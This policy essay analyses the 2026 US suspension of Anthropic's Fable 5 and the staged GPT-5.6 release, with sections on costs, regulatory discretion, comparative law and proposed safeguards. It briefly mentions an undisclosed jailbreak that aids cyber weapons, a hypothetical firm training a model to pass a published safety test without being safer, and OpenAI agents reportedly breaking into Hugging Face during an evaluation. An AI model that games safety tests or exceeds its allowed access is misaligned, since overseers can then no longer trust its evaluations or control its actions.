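The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 cost Anthropic at most about $2.3 billion in sales over those days. The company's revenue was reportedly running at over $47 billion a year in May 2026, or about $2.3 billion every 18 days. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. That puts second-quarter revenue at about $11.6 billion, which is also about $2.3 billion every 18 days.

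The actual loss was probably much smaller, because $2.3 billion is what the whole company earned. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout, according to San Marino RTV's *Pressioni governo Usa su Anthropic*, and Fable 5 had been out for only three days. Most customers could keep using the model they had used the week before. If Fable 5 would have raised Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, the suspension cost about $0.23 billion. The tenth is a guess, and no direct estimate seems to be public. The $0.23 billion also leaves out any customers who switched to a rival for good.

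Anthropic's growth slowed after the suspension. Its prospectus gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so its sales must have more than doubled between the first and second quarters. But thezvi attributes the slower third quarter to other causes, including customers' dislike of several Anthropic models and a strong new model from OpenAI. The suspension may have contributed, but we can't tell how much from quarterly totals.

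Delays also cost customers money. Kundu reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that OpenAI claimed Terra, the mid-priced version of GPT-5.6, performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the cost. If so, a company spending $100,000 a day on GPT-5.5 spent about $650,000 more over the 13-day preview than it would have with Terra.

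Legion, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government over the loss of Fable 5. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, and it said the order had cut off the newest tool they were using. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* quotes its claim that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact". Legion called the harm "existential", which is hard to believe because the tool had been available for only three days. It was also planning to ask for an emergency court order, which would require it to show irreparable harm.

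### Uncertainty

A company can plan for a delay if it knows how long it will last, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could plan that way in June 2026. If every licence took 18 days, for example, Larkfield could often apply 18 days earlier and book its advertising and data-centre capacity for the right week.

OpenAI was one of the companies that worked with the White House on the executive order, and on 2 June Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right". Three weeks later his company was withholding its new model from nearly everyone. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist*, OpenAI had thought it might have to release the model in stages, but hadn't expected a limit of about 20 partners or government approval for each one. A smaller developer would have had little chance of predicting how officials would use the policy, since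 even a company that helped shape it couldn't.

Anthropic didn't know what standard it had to meet. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that no developer could yet make a model that resisted every jailbreak. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes Anthropic's warning that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate, because it wanted its product back. But if one narrow jailbreak is enough to get a model suspended, Larkfield can't remove that risk by testing, however much it spends.

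The danger grows as developers commit to larger fixed costs. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, which Anthropic expects in December. At that rate, eighteen days would cost about $1.8 billion, whether or not the government lets Anthropic sell its best model. Anthropic could use the chips for older models or for training, but it couldn't return them.

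Anthropic can afford an 18-day suspension, since thezvi puts its cash at $131 billion. A start-up with $10 million left, spending $4 million a week, would run out of money before the suspension ended. Investors may therefore demand better terms from a small developer that needs a permit, or refuse to back it.

Anthropic warned investors that the government could impose similar restrictions again and that this could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The warning is weak evidence of how large the risk is, because companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. There don't seem to be any reports of a developer cancelling a model or moving abroad because of the events of June.

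### Which firms gain

The GPT-5.6 preview gave about 20 organisations an advantage because, for 13 days, they could write software and look for security flaws with a model their competitors couldn't buy. Altman objected to the government "picking the customers", but accounts differ on who picked them. Stan reports that the government approved each partner individually. OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, in an announcement quoted in Android Authority's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Perhaps OpenAI drew up the list and officials didn't object to anyone on it.

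A small or unknown company was unlikely to get access, whether OpenAI or the government chose the 20 partners. OpenAI would want its most valuable customers on the list, and officials would want organisations they already trusted. Kundu couldn't find out what criteria the government used, so a company left out had no way to learn what would have qualified it. OpenAI complained that limited access kept its best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. That would work against a policy meant to prevent hacking, although the partners may have included some of the most important defenders.

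Companies with good contacts also find it easier to raise concerns about someone else's product. *Investor and Informant*, an AI Central newsletter article, reports that Amazon's chief executive phoned the Treasury Secretary on 11 June about a flaw his researchers had found in Fable 5, and that at least five other companies contacted officials that day or the next. Amazon sells competing models, which the order didn't affect, but it has also invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic and is its main cloud provider, so it probably had more to lose than to gain from Anthropic's troubles. Amazon also reportedly took the flaw to Anthropic first, according to ITPro. Still, few start-ups could have phoned the Treasury Secretary about a rival's model, or about their own if someone complained.

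It is less clear which American developers benefit. OpenAI could sell GPT-5.5 while Fable 5 was offline, but its own launch was then delayed. Developers whose models are too weak to fall under the review framework don't have to wait, which helps newcomers until they catch up with the leaders.

Foreign developers gain more clearly, because they don't need Washington's permission to sell outside the United States. Within a day of the order, the Chinese company Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and told foreign customers that they couldn't rely on American models. Zhipu's shares closed 33% higher the following Monday, according to the newsletter AI Central, though part of that rise was a response to the new model. The newsletter also claims that Zhipu and other Chinese developers had trained their models partly on answers from Anthropic's models. If so, restrictions on Anthropic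 hurt them too.

Some governments reacted by wanting models of their own. The suspension increased interest in home-grown AI in India, according to Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department*. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that tighter American rules could let competitors in less regulated places grow faster (summarised in Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*). India would need years to build a serious rival to American models, but a customer in Delhi could download GLM-5.2 much sooner and, if it works well enough, may not return to American models.

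### New firms and hydropower licences

Grandy and Hiatt (2020), in *State Agency Discretion and Entrepreneurship in Regulated Markets*, found that officials with a lot of discretion disfavoured big, established companies in American hydropower, contrary to what one might expect. They studied all 525 licence applications that companies and cooperatives made between 1978 and 2014. The federal government issues the licences, but a state can delay a licence or add conditions to it because the state controls the certificate that the project meets its water standards. About 91% of the applicants eventually got a licence, and the average wait for a decision was 1,627 days.

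Grandy and Hiatt scored each state's discretion from 0 to 100, giving higher scores to states with fewer and weaker laws limiting what their agencies may do to private property. They then compared waiting times, allowing for the type and size of the project, formal objections, lawsuits and many other differences. Start-ups got their licences 22.5% faster relative to established companies for each standard deviation of extra discretion. They estimate that waiting could cost a new hydropower firm up to $7,740 a day in lost revenue. New firms in high-discretion states got a decision about 351 days sooner than average, which could be worth up to $2.7 million.

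Their explanation is that civil servants want to be fair and tend to sympathise with the underdog, while elected politicians listen to companies that give them money. One official told them he was "more amenable to independent applicants" than to "the big guys". Established companies gave state politicians just under $10,000 on average, compared with $80 for new ones. Companies that gave money tended to get licences faster, but that advantage shrank where agencies had more discretion.

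Discretion no longer helped new firms in states where one party controlled a chamber of the legislature by less than 5%. There, it was associated with waits for new firms that were 57% longer when the upper chamber was close and 51% longer when the lower chamber was. Grandy and Hiatt think politicians facing a tight election watch the agencies more closely on behalf of their donors.

The American AI cases look more like those states than like a quiet water agency. The Commerce Secretary signed the letters to Anthropic himself and phoned Altman about GPT-5.6. The hydropower results held in states where politicians appoint the heads of all the agencies involved, but a cabinet member who deals directly with an applicant is much more involved than a politician who appoints agency heads. Discretion also helped companies that operated only in the state where they applied. A similar preference for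 local firms may explain why every organisation on the first approved list for Mythos 5 was American, although national security is a simpler explanation.

The study has limits even for hydropower. Laws on private property are an indirect measure of discretion, and states that pass them may differ in ways the researchers couldn't observe. Comparing each state only with itself over time gave similar results but required dropping 24 states. The study also measured how quickly agencies approved projects, not whether they used approvals to get something else from applicants. It gives good reason to doubt that discretion always protects large firms, but it can't show that a small AI developer would do well under the Commerce Department.

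### Effort spent on officials

A company that depends on an official's goodwill will spend time and money on keeping it. Some of this work in June and July 2026 was clearly useful, such as the technical talks with officials about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but other efforts had less to do with safety. Altman spent the days after the executive order in meetings with officials and congressional leaders in Washington, according to IBTimes UK. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts called for an end to the restrictions on Anthropic.

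Companies also care about which officials they have to please. 凤凰网科技's *奥特曼回应GPT‑5.6发布受限* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI and others had been pressing for CAISI to keep an important role in testing and worried when Trump's order gave more of the work to cybersecurity and national security officials. A developer that has spent two years getting to know one set of testers loses much of the benefit if another agency takes over.

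OpenAI was also discussing a possible government stake in the company. IBTimes UK cites a CNBC report that these talks had been going on for more than a year, which means they began long before the review of GPT-5.6. No evidence connects the two. But a company involved in both may wonder whether an answer in one will affect the other, and so may its rivals.

Japan's currency system shows how a regulator can redirect the effort firms put into lobbying. A firm that received foreign currency at the official rate could make an easy profit, which economists call a rent, from holding it, so firms lobbied for it. Okazaki and Korenaga found that MITI's published criteria, which often rewarded exports and production capacity, limited the lobbying. Firms then competed for currency by exporting more and installing more machines, which raised exports and investment across the economy.

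The competition served MITI's goal of increasing exports, but it may have caused some waste. Imported wool sold for much more in Japan than it cost, so a spinner could afford to sell some cloth abroad at a loss if that earned it more currency for wool. Spinners might also have bought machines they didn't need.

Suppose a government divided scarce chips among developers according to a safety score. One developer, Larkfield, has a model that helps a beginner break into a hospital's computers on 3 of 20 attempts, and reducing that to 1 would earn Larkfield extra chips worth $40 million. Larkfield could make the model safer for $60 million, or spend $5 million training it to refuse any request that resembles the published test. Only the second option would be profitable, but it would leave the hospital exposed to anyone who worded the request differently. Larkfield could also make the model refuse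 almost all computer security requests, but then it would be useless to the hospital's own security staff.

Exports are harder to fake than a safety score because a foreign customer has to pay something for the goods. The regulator could make cheating harder by publishing how it calculates the score and who runs the tests, while keeping the test questions secret and changing them often. Lowering developers' scores for each jailbreak they report would be a mistake, since those that searched hardest would get the fewest chips. Large companies would also start with an advantage because they already have safety teams, and the chips they won could help them stay ahead.

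Even a crude score might be better than the American review framework's secret benchmarks, because developers could compete on it openly.

### What a firm gets for complying

Altman was much happier with the review once it was over. He told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" after government testers found problems, though the company had argued that some of the behaviour they questioned was good. Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing* also reports that he was impressed by the government's technical ability. This is the best evidence that the two-week delay improved the model, but it isn't strong, because Altman didn't say what the changes were and expected to need the same officials' goodwill for his next release.

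He also suggested why a company might want the government's approval. If developers can't be confident in their safety claims, he said, "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". A hospital can't easily check what Larkfield says about its model, so it may be more willing to buy one that government testers have examined. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) described GPT-5.6 as the first American frontier model to pass such a review, and OpenAI could advertise it that way. No published evidence shows that passing the review won OpenAI any customers.

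A clearance also reassures buyers only if they expect it to last. Fable 5's customers lost access to the model even though the government had tested it. Altman would accept reviews if they were understandable, fair and fast, according to JawaPos' *Sam Altman Ungkap OpenAI Ubah Strategi Peluncuran AI* (2026). Anthropic likewise wanted a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

Careful firms may gain the most from a requirement that applies to everyone. Suppose the hospital test costs Larkfield $50 million, which its managers would pay for a safer model. But if Larkfield runs the test and a rival skips it, the rival launches three weeks earlier and Larkfield also loses $300 million in sales. Its managers won't pay $350 million, so they skip the test too. If both companies have to run it, Larkfield pays only the $50 million.

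Anthropic seems to be in this position. It has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. That condition could be an honest account of the problem or a convenient excuse, and a requirement that applied to every developer would show which it is.

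The American restrictions of June 2026 didn't apply equally to all developers. The order to Anthropic covered two of its models, and its competitors could keep selling theirs. Officials could give every developer the same informal guidance, but each would have to trust that its rivals weren't getting easier terms in private. A published rule would remove that doubt among American companies, though companies like Larkfield could still lose sales abroad to Zhipu.

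## What permit leverage does to the regulator's legitimacy

A regulator has legitimacy when firms, courts and the public accept that it is entitled to decide and that it decides fairly. When people say a regulator has lost legitimacy, they may mean that it broke the law, treated someone unfairly, or isn't making anyone safer. A firm that suspects its rivals of getting easier terms may still do what the regulator wants, but it will probably trust the regulator less.

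A regulator can fail on safety, legality or equal treatment without failing on the others. The FDA's conditions on thalidomide, for example, were easier to defend on safety grounds than on legal ones. A regulator could also stay within the law, treat every developer alike, and still license a model that helps someone shut down a hospital.

### Whether fair treatment brings more cooperation

The threat of losing a permit is a weak deterrent when the regulator can't see what a firm is doing. Suppose a careful hospital test costs Larkfield $50 million more than a careless one, and the regulator has only a 5% chance of spotting the difference. If the regulator refuses the permit in half the cases it spots, and a refusal costs Larkfield $1.5 billion, the careless test has an expected penalty of $37.5 million, which is less than it saves. Larkfield's managers would then need another reason to run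 the careful test, such as respect for the regulator.

The best-known evidence that fair treatment creates respect for authorities comes from policing. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, such as those on speeding and littering. Respondents' views of the authorities depended more on whether they felt fairly treated than on whether they got the result they wanted. But Tyler relied on people's own reports, and law-abiding people may be more likely to see the police as fair.

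An experiment can deal with that last problem. Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues (2013), in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, studied 60 roadside breath-testing operations in Queensland. In a randomly chosen half, officers followed a script to explain the test, ask for the driver's views and thank the driver. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police, though only about 13% of all drivers returned the questionnaire. A similar trial in Scotland found no such benefit. Nagin and Telep (2017) concluded in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* that fair treatment and obedience are correlated, but that nobody had convincingly shown that one causes the other.

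There is less research on regulated businesses. In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1994) followed Australian nursing homes, which inspectors rated against 31 standards. Homes whose managers felt that inspectors trusted them tended to do better at the next inspection. A nursing home has much less money at stake than an AI developer, so the study only weakly supports expecting fair procedure to change how Larkfield tests its models. Fair procedure may have more effect on tasks such as reporting jailbreaks, where officials depend on what the company chooses to tell them.

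### Delayed flats and refused water in Japan

In 1972 a developer applied to build a block of flats in Shinagawa, Tokyo, and the neighbours objected. Officials told the developer to settle with the neighbours, and meanwhile withheld the building confirmation, a certificate that the plans met the building code. The developer negotiated for some months, then demanded a decision and later sued over the delay.

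Japan's Supreme Court ruled in the case in July 1985 that officials could delay a permit decision while the developer was negotiating willingly. Once the developer had clearly and seriously refused to continue, officials had to decide, unless the refusal was so unreasonable that it offended society's sense of justice. Miwa and Ramseyer describe the ruling as forbidding cities to refuse permits to uncooperative developers, but they omit that the court allowed officials to wait during willing negotiations.

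Under that rule, Larkfield could tell the official in writing that it won't run the hospital test and wants a decision on its application. If the official then kept delaying the decision to wait for the test, Larkfield could claim damages for every extra day. But it would have to be willing to annoy the official, and the Shinagawa developer waited twelve years for the final ruling.

Musashino, a Tokyo suburb, went further than delay. New flats were filling its schools, so the city asked developers to give land or money for more classrooms, and it refused to supply water to one that wouldn't. Prosecutors charged the mayor in 1978, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1989. In 1993 the court ruled in favour of a developer who had paid and wanted the money back. Refusing the water was linkage, much like holding back Larkfield's cooling water over a hacking test. But Japanese law required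 the city to supply water unless it had a good reason not to, and an official with broad discretion over a licence has no similar duty to grant it.

A case from 1969 is closer to AI. A Japanese group wanted to show industrial equipment at trade fairs in Beijing and Shanghai. MITI refused the export permit because some of the equipment was on the list of COCOM, an informal agreement among American allies to keep sensitive technology from communist countries. The Tokyo District Court held the refusal illegal. The statute let MITI refuse exports for direct economic reasons, and the court didn't count the risk of American retaliation as one. On that reasoning, even a sensible security concern can't justify refusing a permit if the legislature didn't include it in the grounds for refusal.

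Japan put some of these limits into its Administrative Procedure Act of 1993:

- Officials must rely on voluntary cooperation and can't penalise anyone for declining guidance (Article 32).
- If an applicant makes clear that it won't follow advice to change or withdraw its application, officials can't obstruct its rights by continuing to press (Article 33).
- Officials can't get their way by pretending that they could or would use a permit power (Article 34).
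- They must make clear what they want, why, and who is responsible, and usually put it in writing if asked (Article 35). Since 2015, an official who mentions a permit power must also cite the law behind it and explain why it applies.

The Act doesn't cover guidance from local governments, so it wouldn't have applied directly in Musashino.

### American limits on what a permit can cost

American courts have developed their strictest limits on permit conditions in disputes over land. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission agreed on the condition that they let the public walk across their beach, which it justified by arguing that the house would block the view of the sea from the road. The Supreme Court struck down the condition because public access to the beach would not improve the view.

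In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court added that a condition must be roughly proportionate to the project's effects. The owner of a hardware store wanted a bigger building, and the city asked for about a tenth of her land for flood protection and a path. The city hadn't shown that the path was proportionate to the extra traffic her store would bring. *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended both tests to demands for money, and to cases where the agency denies the permit because the applicant rejected the condition.

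The *Nollan* test probably doesn't cover a demand for the hospital test, because Congress could order every developer to run it without paying them. The *Nollan* cases rest on the constitutional ban on taking property without compensation, so they apply when an agency asks for something it would otherwise have to pay for, such as land or money. If the *Nollan* test did apply, a water authority that demanded a hacking test would clearly fail it. Larkfield would have a much better case against a county that made it fund a public computing centre before approving its data centre.

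A licence to sell a product is even further from these cases. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court let the EPA require pesticide makers to hand over secret data in return for registration, as long as they knew the terms when they applied and the terms served a legitimate purpose. A court might treat government access to a model's safeguards the same way. But Larkfield doesn't know the terms, because it has only a remark made at a meeting.

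Under *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), officials may try to persuade a company, but they can't use their power over it to punish someone else's speech. New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, allegedly told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped working with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment.

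If an official got a cloud company to drop Larkfield for criticising the government, *Vullo* would help Larkfield. It probably wouldn't help if the official's complaint was about the missing hospital test, unless a court treated releasing a model as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people use it to write, but not its weights. They expect courts to accept a licensing system for models if Congress authorises it and it has proper procedures.

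### The ruling on the Pentagon's blacklist

Anthropic has already won one case that relied partly on *Vullo*, over the Pentagon's decision in March to label the company a supply-chain risk. The case didn't cover the export controls of June. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the government in public.

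The timing helped persuade her. Anthropic had kept the same limits on military use for two years, while officials praised its models and gave it a high security clearance. The talk of a supply-chain risk began only after the disagreement became public. The day after the Pentagon finalized the designation, the official who had written the case for it told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

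Judge Lin also found that the government should have told Anthropic about its security concerns and let the company reply before acting on them. Officials had feared that the company might switch off or alter its models during a military operation. Anthropic explained that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. Officials might have avoided the mistake if they had asked beforehand, so fair procedure can make decisions more accurate as well as more acceptable.

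Courts don't always put such concerns first. In April another court refused to suspend Anthropic's supply-chain risk label, calling the company's losses "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court gave more weight to the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during a conflict. That court was deciding whether to grant an emergency pause, while Judge Lin ruled after seeing the government's full record, and her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from other suppliers.

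### The law behind the June controls

No court has decided whether the June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were legal. The Commerce Department imposed them through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls their extension to models and model access unprecedented.

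Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the regulation and the statute that the letter relied on. The regulation covers military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The statute allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Letting someone use a model may not be an export. When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the answer crosses the border but the weights stay on the company's servers. Under the department's rules, giving a foreigner in the United States access to technology is an export only if it "releases" the technology, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could argue that access to a model releases the technology because a rival can partly copy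 the model by collecting enough of its answers, a method called distillation. But a programmer can also work backwards from finished software to its source code, and the rules don't treat giving finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) called the government's authority "facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He thought it was clearest for the model weights, which some of Anthropic's foreign staff work with, and arguable for certain answers, such as those that help with a cyberattack. He was less sure about ordinary use. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover remote access. The department could probably have defended a control on the weights, but a control on every foreign customer would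 have been harder to justify.

Legion, the legal software company, sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion had dropped its claims by 7 July. Anthropic wasn't part of the suit. When reporters asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter, CNA reported. Anthropic had gone to court over the Pentagon's label, but in June, resolving the matter with the administration was a quicker way to get its models back.

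A longer case would also have been difficult. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the law that usually lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions, so a challenger must argue instead that officials violated the Constitution or clearly went beyond the statute.

### The security case for the order

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would misuse the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. The letter gave little detail, but David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein quotes. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown officials a jailbreak that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic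 refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the department's head of export controls, told Congress the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. These explanations are compatible, since a jailbreak would make the models more useful to a foreign intelligence agency.

The government's strongest argument is that officials had credible evidence of a dangerous flaw in a model anyone could use, and couldn't know who else would find it. An export letter took effect the same day, while a public explanation might have taught attackers the technique. If Sacks is right, officials also told Anthropic about the problem and gave it a chance to fix it. The Pentagon had threatened Anthropic with the supply-chain label days in advance, but the company learned the factual basis for it only through its lawsuit.

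The case depends on how serious the flaw was. If other public models could already do the same things, as Anthropic says, switching off this one protected very few people. The government hasn't published its evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

### Unlimited discretion and shakedowns

The Cato Institute objects to the lack of limits on this power. The government doesn't have to publish its reasons, apply set criteria, show any threshold level of danger or offer an appeal. A future president could use the same power against a company whose model seemed "too woke". Companies can still make constitutional claims, so Cato goes too far when it says they cannot get a court to review such decisions. But Judge Lin had unusually blunt public statements by officials as evidence, and a court would have far less if an official simply let Larkfield's application wait.

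Kessler made the threat fairly plain when he testified that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary review process in the executive order of 2 June. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the real question for the industry is how voluntary the process is after the controls on Anthropic. Under Japan's Article 35, an official who made a threat like Kessler's while giving a company guidance would have to name the legal power and explain why it applied.

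Pollack (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *Governance by Shakedown*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare. In a shakedown, as Pollack defines it, the government cites a legal or policy reason to use a discretionary power against a chosen target, causes or threatens serious harm, and offers relief in return for concessions. Ordinary law enforcement can also end in a settlement, but it usually investigates before it punishes, chooses targets based on evidence, and seeks remedies that match the violation.

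His AI example, the Pentagon's label, fits well, but the June controls fit less neatly. The harm did come before any formal hearing, and Anthropic did make promises to end it. But its main concessions, a better classifier and closer cooperation on testing, were directly related to the danger officials had described. Its promises about future models went beyond the jailbreak but still concerned safety.

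Whether officials chose their target fairly is harder to judge. The EFF, a digital rights group, says the government has repeatedly singled out one AI company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But within two weeks, officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic wasn't the whole explanation. That was only a request, however, whereas Anthropic's order came with penalties.

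Pollack also shows that officials can get results without being seen as legitimate. In 2025 President Trump issued orders against five large law firms. Four sued and won in the district courts, but the fifth settled within a week, and eight firms he hadn't formally targeted also made deals. Together the nine promised nearly $1 billion in legal work. A regulator could likewise get Larkfield to run the hospital test while losing every case brought against it, because Larkfield needs its licence long before a court will rule. The managers who gave in may tell officials as little as they can.

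### The cost of doing nothing

Officials can also lose the public's trust by failing to act. Suppose the official knows that Larkfield's model helped a beginner break into the test hospital on three of twenty attempts, but lets it go on sale because no law clearly allows a delay. If someone then uses the model to close a real hospital, few patients will care that the official stayed within the law.

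Governments often respond to a disaster by changing who regulates. Mark and Scher note that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. A regulator that keeps to its weak powers may therefore lose them to a new regulator with stronger ones. There has already been a warning in AI, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July during a security evaluation.

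Kessler faced pressure from two members of Congress. Pramila Jayapal worried that the June order was ad hoc enforcement, and Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward at all. To address both concerns, an agency needs clear authority to act and rules for using it.

Acting quickly protects the regulator's reputation only if the action seems to help. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had read the jailbreak findings and thought the questions in them were ones "normal defenders would ask AI". She called the government's response an own goal. The think tank CEPA says the order hurt people who defend computer systems and angered Europeans. These critics may be underrating the jailbreak, but the government has given them little reason to change their minds.

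### Which safeguard answers which complaint

The criticisms call for different remedies, and each remedy has a gap.

| Safeguard | Complaint it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Firms can't tell what officials want, or suspect that rivals get easier terms | Criteria can be vague or go out of date |
| Written reasons | Officials hide their motives or get facts wrong | Officials can decide first and write the reasons later |
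| Deadlines | Delay punishes a firm without anyone having to justify it | Officials may refuse a permit because they ran out of time |
| Appeal | The decision was illegal or mistaken | A ruling may come after the launch date, and firms may be afraid to sue |
| Keeping unrelated demands out | Officials use a safety permit for politics or favours | Safety demands can still be excessive |

The Pentagon case shows why officials need to put their reasons in writing before they decide. Hegseth announced the label on a Friday, and his department prepared its factual case the next business day. Judge Lin treated the rush as a sign of pretext. Reasons help more if the company can answer them while officials might still change their minds. Before the government labels an organisation a security threat, appeal courts in Washington usually require it to disclose its unclassified evidence and hear a reply,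 unless it can show that warning the organisation would be dangerous.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a system that combines several of these safeguards. Congress would create an independent agency to review frontier models for 30 days before release. If someone reported an urgent danger later, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim before it could impose a temporary restriction, and 30 days to publish a written decision. A restriction would lapse if the agency missed its deadline, and the company could go to court. The remedy would depend on the danger, so a narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring.

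A full 30-day block would cost Larkfield $0.5 billion, compared with $0.3 billion for an 18-day suspension like Anthropic's, so Rasser's plan could be more expensive for a developer than what happened in June. But Larkfield would know when the block would end and what it had to prove, and it would be less likely to face a full block over a small flaw.

Meeting these deadlines would take a much larger staff. Rasser says CAISI, the obvious body to build on, has about 30 people and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. Without more of both, it would either let restrictions on dangerous models lapse or approve whatever models its few testers had time to test.

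To show that a restriction made people safer, the regulator would have to publish its test results, since none of these safeguards shows that. Just Security suggested in June that the department could end speculation about its motives by explaining the threat, the steps needed to remove it, and whether other models had the same weakness. The department could explain all three without revealing the details of the jailbreak.

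Keeping unrelated demands out is easy by comparison. A statute could list the dangers a release licence may address and forbid officials to raise anything else while an application is pending. The official could still ask Larkfield for the hospital test, but not for a change in how the model talks about the president.
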